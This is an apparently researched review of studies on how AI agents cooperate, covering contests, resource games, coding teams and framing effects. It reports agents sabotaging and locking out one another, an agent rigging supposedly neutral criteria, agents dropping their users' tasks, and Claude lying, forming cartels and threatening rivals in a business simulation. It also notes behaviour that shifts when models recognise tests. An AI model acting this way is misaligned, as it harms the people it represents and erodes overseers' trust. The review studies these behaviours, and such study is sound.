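Smith and colleagues used the protocol for a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Besides the labour dispute, it included four types of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants playing social dilemmas on a reality show. Teams could test their agents on public scenarios, but the organisers scored the final entries on 14 others.

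Every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024. The teams wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and determine what the model was asked. Using the same model kept the contest fair, but the results only compare ways of building an agent around one weak model. They don't show how well today's models cooperate.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in a scenario, to 1, the highest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 summary, *Concordia Contest*, counted 15 entries that beat the best of the organisers' own simple agents. But in their later analysis, Smith and colleagues found that only five were clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent", and that the other apparent improvements could be due to chance.

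Before the contest, the organisers labelled each type of scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the skill that most distinguished the top entries from the baseline.

The effects of these labels are hard to separate from those of the situations themselves. Four of the five types of situation, all except haggling, had the persuasion label, so persuasion may seem difficult partly because haggling was easier. Only the reality show had the label for following conventions. Showing that persuasion itself causes the difficulty would require versions of the same situation with and without a need to persuade anyone.

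The final round showed how much a ranking can depend on the partners. The five best entries and the baseline played against one another. The winner, by Taehun Cha, had placed fourth in the previous round. It looked for common ground among the other agents while considering its own expected profit. Megamind, which had been first, fell to last on the same chess-style rating, below the baseline, although three other ways of combining the results put it fourth out of six.

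### Fitting an agent to the practice scenarios

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the final ones. Smith and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the agents adapted to the cases used in development instead of learning something more general. The teams made 878 submission attempts in total and could get a new public score every day. A team that keeps every change that raises this score will gradually adapt its agent to the public partners, including their quirks.

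Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. In a survey after the contest, participants also complained that the organisers had changed the model used for evaluation partway through, which made earlier and later scores harder to compare.

Some teams tried to exploit the format. One entry tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and another switched strategies depending on whether it classified itself as a resident among allies or a visitor. They finished only 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first ranking. But a stronger model might be better at recognising its copies, and it could then do well in resident mode while treating strangers badly. Claude Opus 4.8's preference for sharing with agents that carried its own name suggests that this risk is real, which is a good reason to report resident and visitor scores separately.

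### Newer models in unfamiliar worlds

The best evidence on much newer models comes from *OpenSocialJax*, in which Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five agents in a simulated world. They drew its layout and hidden rules from tens of millions of possibilities, and kept the rules the same for the five trials of an episode. Agents could keep notes from one trial to the next. They could see nearby agents but not talk to them, and each agent was told in its prompt that only the apples it ate itself counted towards its score.

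In the first of the two games, OpenCleanup, apples grow only if the river is clean enough. To clean it, agents must pick up two tools in the right order, and only 7 of the 16 possible orders have any effect. In the second, OpenHarvest, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so if agents eat every apple in a patch, no more grow there. An apple's colour and ripeness determine its point value and how quickly another replaces it, and agents have to discover these rules too.

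Guo and colleagues first tested eight models, each in teams of five copies of itself. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. In OpenHarvest, its agents averaged 13.5 points per trial, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the other six models. Yet every team exhausted the orchard before the trial ended.

In OpenCleanup, a shrinking share of the agents did most of the cleaning as the trials went on. This could be division of labour or free-riding. Guo and colleagues distinguished the two by checking how much each team cleaned in total. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemma 4 31B kept up both their cleaning and their scores, which suggests division of labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less over time and also ate fewer apples. One GPT-6-Luna agent noted that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

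The researchers then formed a mixed team of five different models: Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team ate more apples than any team made up of copies of one model, except Claude's. But Claude got far fewer than it had among its copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most from being in the mixed team. A user who compared only individual scores would conclude that Claude was a poor choice, although the others depended on its work.

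Claude may have cleaned out of self-interest rather than altruism. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. A single cooperator among four selfish agents ate more apples than a selfish agent in a team where nobody cooperated, because there is little to eat without cleaning. An agent that expects nobody else to clean may therefore have a selfish reason to clean.

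In OpenHarvest, the mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as the weaker teams had, and Claude's score fell to the level of the others. Claude had started to leave fewer apples to regrow, writing in its notes that "apples held back mostly go to others". It could fire a beam that temporarily removed another agent, and it tried this on the greediest one, but noted that doing so once or twice had not been enough.

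The same model looked cooperative in the river game but not in the apple game, partly because one agent can clean a river for everyone but can't make four others leave apples on the trees. Claude reasonably responded to its partners by eating quickly, since holding back would have saved few apples. The agents might have agreed on a limit if they could have talked, as communication helped preserve the lake in Piatti and colleagues' experiments.

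These results come from only three episodes per game, so small differences between models mean little. The mixed team also included the same five models each time, so the results show how Claude does with the other four, but not how it would do with the wide range of partners that Concordia's protocol requires.

### Coordination in the kitchen

In the orchard, selfishness and poor coordination can both cause failure. Cooking games remove selfishness as a cause, because the players share a goal. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the video game Overcooked so that neither player can finish a dish alone. A chef and an assistant work in separate parts of a kitchen with different equipment, and they pass ingredients across a shared counter. Only one of them knows the recipe, so they must also talk. The 30 tasks have six levels of difficulty, based on how many actions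 one player must do for the other.

Eleven models, all now old, took the test. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of them completed at three levels.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 68% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 56% | 6% |
| o1-mini | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 22% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best at every level, but o1-mini, which also reasons, did worse than several models that don't. DeepSeek-R1 had defected in every trial of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, so a model can coordinate well with a partner who shares its goal and still act selfishly when interests conflict.

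Sun and colleagues found that models usually understood the goal but had trouble asking for help at the right time and adapting as the task went on. It's unclear how much of the decline at higher levels is a failure of cooperation. Harder dishes require more help from the partner, but they also take longer, and a model that loses track of a long recipe would fail even if it worked alone. Both partners in each pair also ran on the same model, so the results don't show how a model would work with an unfamiliar partner.

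### Human partners

People are the unfamiliar partners that matter most for an assistant. Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained reinforcement-learning agents to play the cooking game Overcooked with copies of themselves. These agents worked well together but much less well with people, who moved differently from the copies. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with real people.

Language models start with an advantage because their training data includes a great deal about how people behave, but they may not use this knowledge. When Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play the Battle of the Sexes with people, it coordinated better if prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

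In the kitchen experiment, people could see a partner's mistake and work around it, while in the simple game they chose without knowing the other player's move. If a person makes up for an agent's mistakes, the pair's score will make the agent look better than it is. A tester can check for this by comparing how much work each partner does, as Guo and colleagues did with cleaning.

### Conventions in large groups

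When many strangers meet repeatedly, they can coordinate by developing a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes experiments by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues on whether language models do this. Each agent in a simulated group started with one of two meaningless options. Agents then took turns seeing what all the others had chosen and choosing again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

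Most of the ten models tended to pick the more popular option anyway. If 60 of 100 agents have chosen the first option, the next agent will probably choose it too. This makes the option slightly more popular, and the whole group may end up agreeing. De Marzo and colleagues describe the strength of each model's tendency with a number, the "majority force". The same mathematics describes how atoms in a magnet align.

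A weak majority force can bring a small group to agreement, but in a large group random choices can keep the two options close to balance. The researchers estimated that groups became too large to agree at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. All these models are old, but the more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups, so current models may well do so too.

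The experiment tests only a small part of what cooperation requires. The agents had nothing to gain or lose, and they could see everyone's choice, whereas a driver in a new country sees only the nearest cars. Copying the majority is also a good rule only when it doesn't matter which option the group picks, as long as everyone picks the same one. De Marzo warns that agents that each behave well alone could settle on harmful behavior as a group by conforming.

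Under the Concordia protocol, a visitor should adopt the local custom if it helps people cooperate and resist it if it doesn't. An agent that always follows the majority would join the strike when three of its four colleagues do, but it would also help strip the orchard if most of the group did. To distinguish a good partner from a conformist, a test must therefore include both groups whose customs are worth following and groups whose customs aren't.

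## How well do teams of AI agents work together?

Developers can avoid the problem of unfamiliar partners by building a team from copies of one model and giving it a single goal. No agent in such a team gains by letting the others down, so if the team does worse than one agent would, the likely cause is how its members divide the work, share what they know or combine their results. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on groups of Claude agents, including the pricing game in which sellers colluded. In several of the other experiments, the agents had a common goal, and they did best when they could work mostly independently.

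### Searching side by side

Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

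The team also used more tokens than the independent agents (27 million compared with 6.5 million), but fewer per flaw found (about 100,000 compared with 310,000). However, roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. If only flaws in the core code count, the team used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. This comparison is rough because the 200,000 figure includes tokens the team used to search outside the core code.

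The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would find more than either alone. Members of the team built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which independent agents with fixed assignments had less freedom to do. Still, this kind of search requires little cooperation, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't harm the other agents' work.

### Building one program

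Software projects are harder to divide, because each part has to work with the others. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad and had baffling interfaces, so the useful results are about how the teams worked. Agents proposed changes to a shared version of the game, and a change took effect only when someone merged it.

In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mostly avoided conflict by working on files they had written almost alone. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and contributed substantially to one another's files. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

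Avoiding shared files isn't necessarily a mistake, since human programmers also divide projects so they get in each other's way less often. Every game was poor, so the experiment can't show that Sonnet 5's approach leads to better software.

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared a single agent with a lead agent that could delegate parts of a program to as many as 20 helpers. On randomly drawn tasks, helpers raised the share of hidden tests that the program passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

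Helpers made more difference on hard tasks, but much of the gain came from extra checking. In one task, the agents had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original to see how it behaved. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with helpers. With a one-sentence instruction to explore the original first, it passed 75% alone. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and helpers added only 2 points. Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork therefore comes from thoroughness that one agent could supply.

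### Two requests for the same code

A single agent isn't always an option, because different people may send their own agents to work on the same program. Suppose one programmer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option of sorting it in descending order. Their agents may both rewrite the same line of code, each in a way that removes the other's change, even though one line could meet both requests. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on such clashing requests and on matching requests, where two new pieces of code have to fit together. A pair succeeded only if the final program met both requests. The table gives the success rates of Claude Opus 4.8.

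| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Matching requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, best messaging system | 32% | 77% |
| Two at once, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 83% |

In 58% of the failures on clashing requests, each agent's code worked alone, but no way of combining the two worked. These are failures of coordination rather than programming skill. Merely knowing about the other agent made no significant difference. Agents that could exchange messages usually discussed the right parts of the code, but they often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Agents did far better when they had the other request word for word from the start (last row), which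 suggests that much of the problem was learning it in time.

Taking turns recovered most of the loss and used about the same number of tokens as working at the same time. But it is slow, and impractical for hundreds of agents. The second agent sometimes overwrote the first one's work, and did so more often when it could see the history of earlier edits (30% of handovers) than when it could not (15%). The agents tended to treat the earlier edits as failed attempts to fulfil the request they had been given themselves.

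Simple duplication of work seems easier to prevent. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave coding agents a shared log of who was working on what. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and the agents' useful output more than tripled.

### Combining what each member knows

Agents can fail to share the facts that matter even when they only have to choose between two options. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a task like the one in which people had to pool private facts to choose the best job candidate. In this version, though, the facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option. The agents held a discussion and then voted.

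In 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models' groups. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was bringing the facts together. Most groups did worse than a coin toss because they stayed with the option that the shared facts favoured. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports a persistent gap of this kind across 15 models, although discussion improved their answers.

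Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical account of when a few agents with the right answer can win over a mistaken majority. It uses three quantities:

- c is the probability that an agent who disagrees with the majority hides this and repeats the majority's answer.
- a is the probability that such an agent then adopts the majority's answer privately too.
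- γ (gamma) measures how strongly open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, after subtracting moves away from it.

When the correct minority is small, its size is multiplied each round by approximately

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows if this number is above 1, which happens when c is below γ/(γ + a). For example, if γ is 0.3 and a is 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. The minority then grows by 14% a round if agents hide their disagreement 20% of the time, and shrinks by 18% a round if they hide it 60% of the time.

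Mansuri and colleagues estimated these quantities for nine models by comparing what agents told the group with what they answered in private. Discussion helped less in groups further above their threshold, and telling agents to answer honestly made it help more. But forcing agents to state their own answer every time helped only one of four models, the old GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private, so withholding their own answers was not their main problem.

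Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared facts that supported their own choice. Discussion helped more with reasoning switched off. This doesn't conflict with Mythos 5's success, since a model can reason well and still share facts that count against its own choice. The agents in this experiment could post only an answer and at most one fact per round, so the results may not apply to unrestricted discussion.

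Teams can also fail because agents trust each other too much. In another of Anthropic's experiments, one agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning of this, but the reports overlapped, so the liar eventually contradicted the honest scouts. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Newer models were generally better at learning which scout to distrust.

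Anthropic notes that making agents more sceptical of everyone would help against the liar but hurt in the voting task, where the group should believe a lone agent with new facts. Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, so the two skills can improve together. Agents have to judge who is likely to know something and whether the other evidence supports what that agent says.

### When identical agents make identical choices

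Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to act alike, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their own working copy of the project. In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

Such coincidences are harmless until agents compete for something scarce. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they sent it automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents also all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their scores. Hofstadter had expected similar players to cooperate.

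Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured what identical choices waste. Nine agents each had one job to finish before a deadline and had to choose between two computing services without seeing one another's choices. Service A could handle six jobs and service B two. A status report still listed A as out of order, but all nine agents received a record showing that it was working again. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of finished jobs is

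min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

The group can therefore finish eight jobs, for instance by sending seven agents to A and two to B. But four of the five models tested sent all or nearly all their agents to A, so only about six jobs got done. Selfishness can't explain this, because when all nine choose A, each has a 6 in 9 chance of success, while an agent that switched to B would be certain to succeed.

Better information about A can't solve this problem, because it leads every agent to the same conclusion. Identical agents that choose at random can't match a planned division of the work either, because too many will sometimes pick the same service. Their best policy is for each to choose A with a probability of about 0.74, which finishes 7.4 jobs on average.

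Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. The table gives the average number of finished jobs.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
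| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have used the number to choose a service. In a related test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was higher. So when agents had different numbers, a few in each group chose B. When they all had the same number, they tended to make the same choice. Every agent chose A in 17 of 24 groups, and most chose B in the other seven, which left much of A's capacity unused.

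Across all groups, GPT-6.1 Sol chose A almost equally often with shared numbers (160 of 216 decisions) and different numbers (158). The agents saw the same set of prompts in both conditions, only grouped differently. Testing one agent at a time would therefore have shown no difference, although the groups finished two more jobs with different numbers.

Unexplained numbers are an unreliable remedy, since they clearly helped only two of the four models. Claude Haiku 5.5 needed a rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. Both it and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs. To reach eight every time, someone would have to assign the places, or the agents would have to be able to talk and divide them up.

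### Who is responsible for the result?

Dividing a job into parts can leave nobody in charge of the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one $500.

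No agent or team could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. A program that treated only 27 patients and discharged the other 73 would already have an average cost of $1,445. Each agent or team therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and at most 5 with the two other models. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, therefore poorly predicts how its teams will behave in other settings.

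On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Coders in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sick patients, and try to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points.

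This analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. Another model identified them from transcripts, and it knew how each run had turned out. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Coders should also often stay within their assigned part of a project, since changing everyone else's code can cause harm.

Many obvious remedies failed. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not close it either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

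In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down what the finished system had to do to be safe and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, only Opus 4.6 still had a sizeable gap between teams and single agents, of 8 points. Naming a lead seems to help because someone then tests the whole program and fixes it. The written requirements alone hardly changed how often this happened, but they apparently made the coders more cautious.

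These remedies make a team choose more like a single agent, but that doesn't necessarily make it better at the task. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score at four times the intended cost. Having a lead doesn't always fix poor teamwork either. In *Worse Together*, a lead that placed the group's order made almost no difference.

### Agents with incompatible orders

Copies of one model can come into conflict if they have different instructions. Anthropic assigned three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. It ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With every model, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Some locked the others out of the system.

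In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the conflict ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it ended by force or was still unsettled when time ran out. Agents that made peace had often realised that the others were following different orders and were not hostile. Many apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a human to decide.

The 98% figure describes only the outcome. In some runs, a Mythos agent won by locking out the others, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may resort to force sooner. A test that recorded only the final state would give the same score to agents that talked from the start and agents that fought first.

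A truce can also be bad for the people the agents represent. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program perform best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. No outcome could have satisfied all three users, but none of them had agreed to a contest. Asking a human was better because it left the decision to someone entitled to make it.

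### Giving up one's own task for the group

Agents can also care too little about their own instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents in the attack on Hugging Face risked or gave up their own tasks to help the group.

The sociologist Or Rubin suggests three explanations, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Models may be so agreeable that other agents can talk them into it, they may imitate the self-sacrifice in the human writing they learned from, or their training may have rewarded the success of a whole group. Researchers could test these explanations by varying how hard other agents press for help and how much the group would gain from it. An agent that is merely agreeable should respond mostly to the pressure, and one trained for group success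 mostly to the gain.

If training is responsible, it will be hard to fix the problem without overcorrecting. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to work under another agent's direction may make them too willing to drop their own task when a group asks. Training them to resist other agents can cause the opposite problem. Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents and to run a business. Claude then lied, formed cartels and threatened its rivals in a competitive version of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

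## Do cooperation tests predict behaviour in use?

Most evidence about how models cooperate comes from games and simulations. A company that wants an agent to negotiate with its suppliers needs to know whether a model that cooperates in a test will also cooperate at work. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that testing models on the prisoner's dilemma again is unlikely to help. The game is too simple, its wording affects how models play, and it probably appears in their training data. A model may seem cooperative because it plays badly, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

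### One game is a poor guide to another

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out most of what a deployed agent has to do, such as finding partners, working out what they want and proposing a deal. But Tilli accepts that a low score in a more complex scenario may reflect weak reasoning rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

If simple games measured a general tendency to cooperate, a model that cooperated in one should usually cooperate in others. Results from *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) make it possible to check this. The benchmark contains 1,535 short, model-written stories about high-stakes decisions, each with the structure of one of six two-player games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them faster, while a rival country faces the same choice.

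Each model played against itself. The table covers five of the 15 models and three of the games, and shows how often each model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. In Chicken, each player gains by standing firm if the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player that doubts its partner can choose a safer option.

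| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash looks much less cooperative than GPT-5.2 in the prisoner's dilemma, but more cooperative in the Stag Hunt. Both results are consistent with a player that cares only about its own payoff. Such a player should defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but should cooperate in the Stag Hunt if it expects its partner to do so. The prisoner's dilemma tests whether a model will give up some of its own payoff, which is only a small part of cooperative intelligence.

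### The same game in different words

Lorè and Heydari's 2023 paper, cited by Tilli, examines how framing influences models' choices. Using published results for three models in four games, *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperated about 31 percentage points more when the prompt described friends sharing something than when it described business, with the same payoffs. The estimate includes a cautious 30% adjustment, but it relies on reconstructed figures rather than new experiments.

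More recent models still show the effect. The models Cobben and colleagues tested cooperated 47% of the time on average in the prisoner's dilemma stories, but only about 9% of the time when shown the payoffs without a story. Adding payoff numbers to the stories had a smaller effect, making the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less common across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast became more cooperative.

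Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75% of the prisoner's dilemma stories. In CoopEval, where the prompt told models to maximise their own points, it almost always defected, as did other newer models. A buyer could not predict from either result alone how the model would behave in a negotiation.

Some sensitivity to framing is reasonable. A story about autonomous weapons involves people whose interests the payoffs leave out, so a model has good reason to treat it differently from a table of numbers. A fairer test of consistency changes a detail that shouldn't affect the model's choice.

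Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got 10. Multiplying every penalty by 100, like converting pounds to pence, doesn't change the best choice.

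Yet all five models changed their behaviour as the multiplier went from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 37% to 45%. The models' rates often moved in different directions, so much of the change cancelled out in the average across models.

Kundu and colleagues found no such problem when they multiplied payoffs by 3 and by 10 in their experiments on similar agents. The two results are compatible because most of the large changes in Han and colleagues' results occurred when the penalties were fractions. The models Kundu and colleagues tested also responded sensibly to a change that does matter, beginning to cooperate at lower levels of similarity when cooperation benefited the partner more without requiring the model to give up more.

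Han and colleagues also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen3-235B and Grok did so at every penalty scale. The game was presented as a criminal interrogation, so the models may have interpreted "cooperative" as helping the police, which in this game means betraying their partner. But this can't explain why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini when the penalties were larger.

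### Cooperation by accident

A model that doesn't understand a game may still make the cooperative choice. Tilli warns that this could give false reassurance, because a more capable successor might understand the game and defect.

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open models in six games. Several of the smallest models chose a number close to the maximum in very different games. This looked like almost perfect cooperation in a game where everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort any player chose, but in a game with a shared pool it meant taking nearly as much as possible. In a third game, ten players had ten rounds to raise 100 tokens, so each needed to give only 1 token per round, but these models gave about 9.

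Two agents can also coordinate because they share a habit. In Cobben and colleagues' simplest coordination game, two copies of a model had to choose the same option without communicating. They succeeded 85% of the time when the payoffs were explicit, partly because models tended to pick whichever option was listed first. Shuffling the options lowered success by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

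Incompetence is a less convincing explanation for why the strongest models cooperate. In Malenfant's experiment, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 always identified which choice would earn them more, and often helped their partner anyway. However, some models identify the better choice but fail to act on it. For example, the models Huynh and colleagues tested kept contributing the equal share when the risk was low. Asking a model what it should do is therefore not enough to establish why it cooperated.

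### Recognising the game or the test

The influence of training data is harder to isolate. A model trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma might repeat the textbook answer, which is to defect. That would explain why Cobben and colleagues' models mostly defected when they were given only the payoffs, but they could also have worked out the answer from those numbers. Han and colleagues' game had a known last round, so the textbook answer was to defect in every round. All five models cooperated much more than that, so they were not simply repeating the textbook answer, though they may have drawn on other training text about repeated games.

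A model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) might cooperate more because it thinks someone is judging its character, or less because it thinks the points are only part of a game. Tilli cites several studies on models behaving differently when they recognise an evaluation, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025). She considers this risk especially high when a scenario looks nothing like the work agents currently do.

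Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples overall, and in no more than 2% of any one model's samples. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The check also covered stories, which are much harder to recognise as artificial than a bare table of payoffs.

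### Measuring properties instead

Tilli proposes splitting cooperation into separate properties of an agent. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has each property and study how it affects the outcome when agents interact. They would then use whole scenarios to check whether agents with a given set of properties behave as predicted.

A narrow property, such as whether a model keeps its promises, is easier to test in many ways. If the model keeps them in a trade, a shared task and a conversation, the result is less likely to be due to the wording of any one prompt. Short tasks may also be harder for a model to recognise as tests.

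Tilli groups the properties into five clusters. The table gives one example from each, with an earlier experiment that bears on it.

| Cluster | Example of a property | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motivations | Treating partners alike when their differences don't matter | Claude Opus 4.8 shared more with agents that had its own name |
| Understanding itself and others | Judging who can be trusted | Mythos 5 usually chose the right route although one scout lied |
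| Communication and commitments | Keeping promises even at a cost | Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always kept its promises, and Qwen3-30B rarely did |
| Social norms | Punishing someone who wrongs a third party | GPT-4o punished more often than o1 |
| Strategy | Looking for mutual gains | Qwen3-235B agents knew each other's priorities but traded badly |

Tilli's list of properties includes coerciveness and deception, because a tester needs to know whether an agent can threaten or mislead others. Tilli doesn't claim that all the properties are desirable.

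The list came from a 2025 workshop, and Tilli acknowledges that it may omit or misdescribe something important, which could make earlier results obsolete. Even a property that seems simple can be hard to define. A broken promise may show untrustworthiness or just poor planning, as when Wyse and colleagues' agents ran out of chips.

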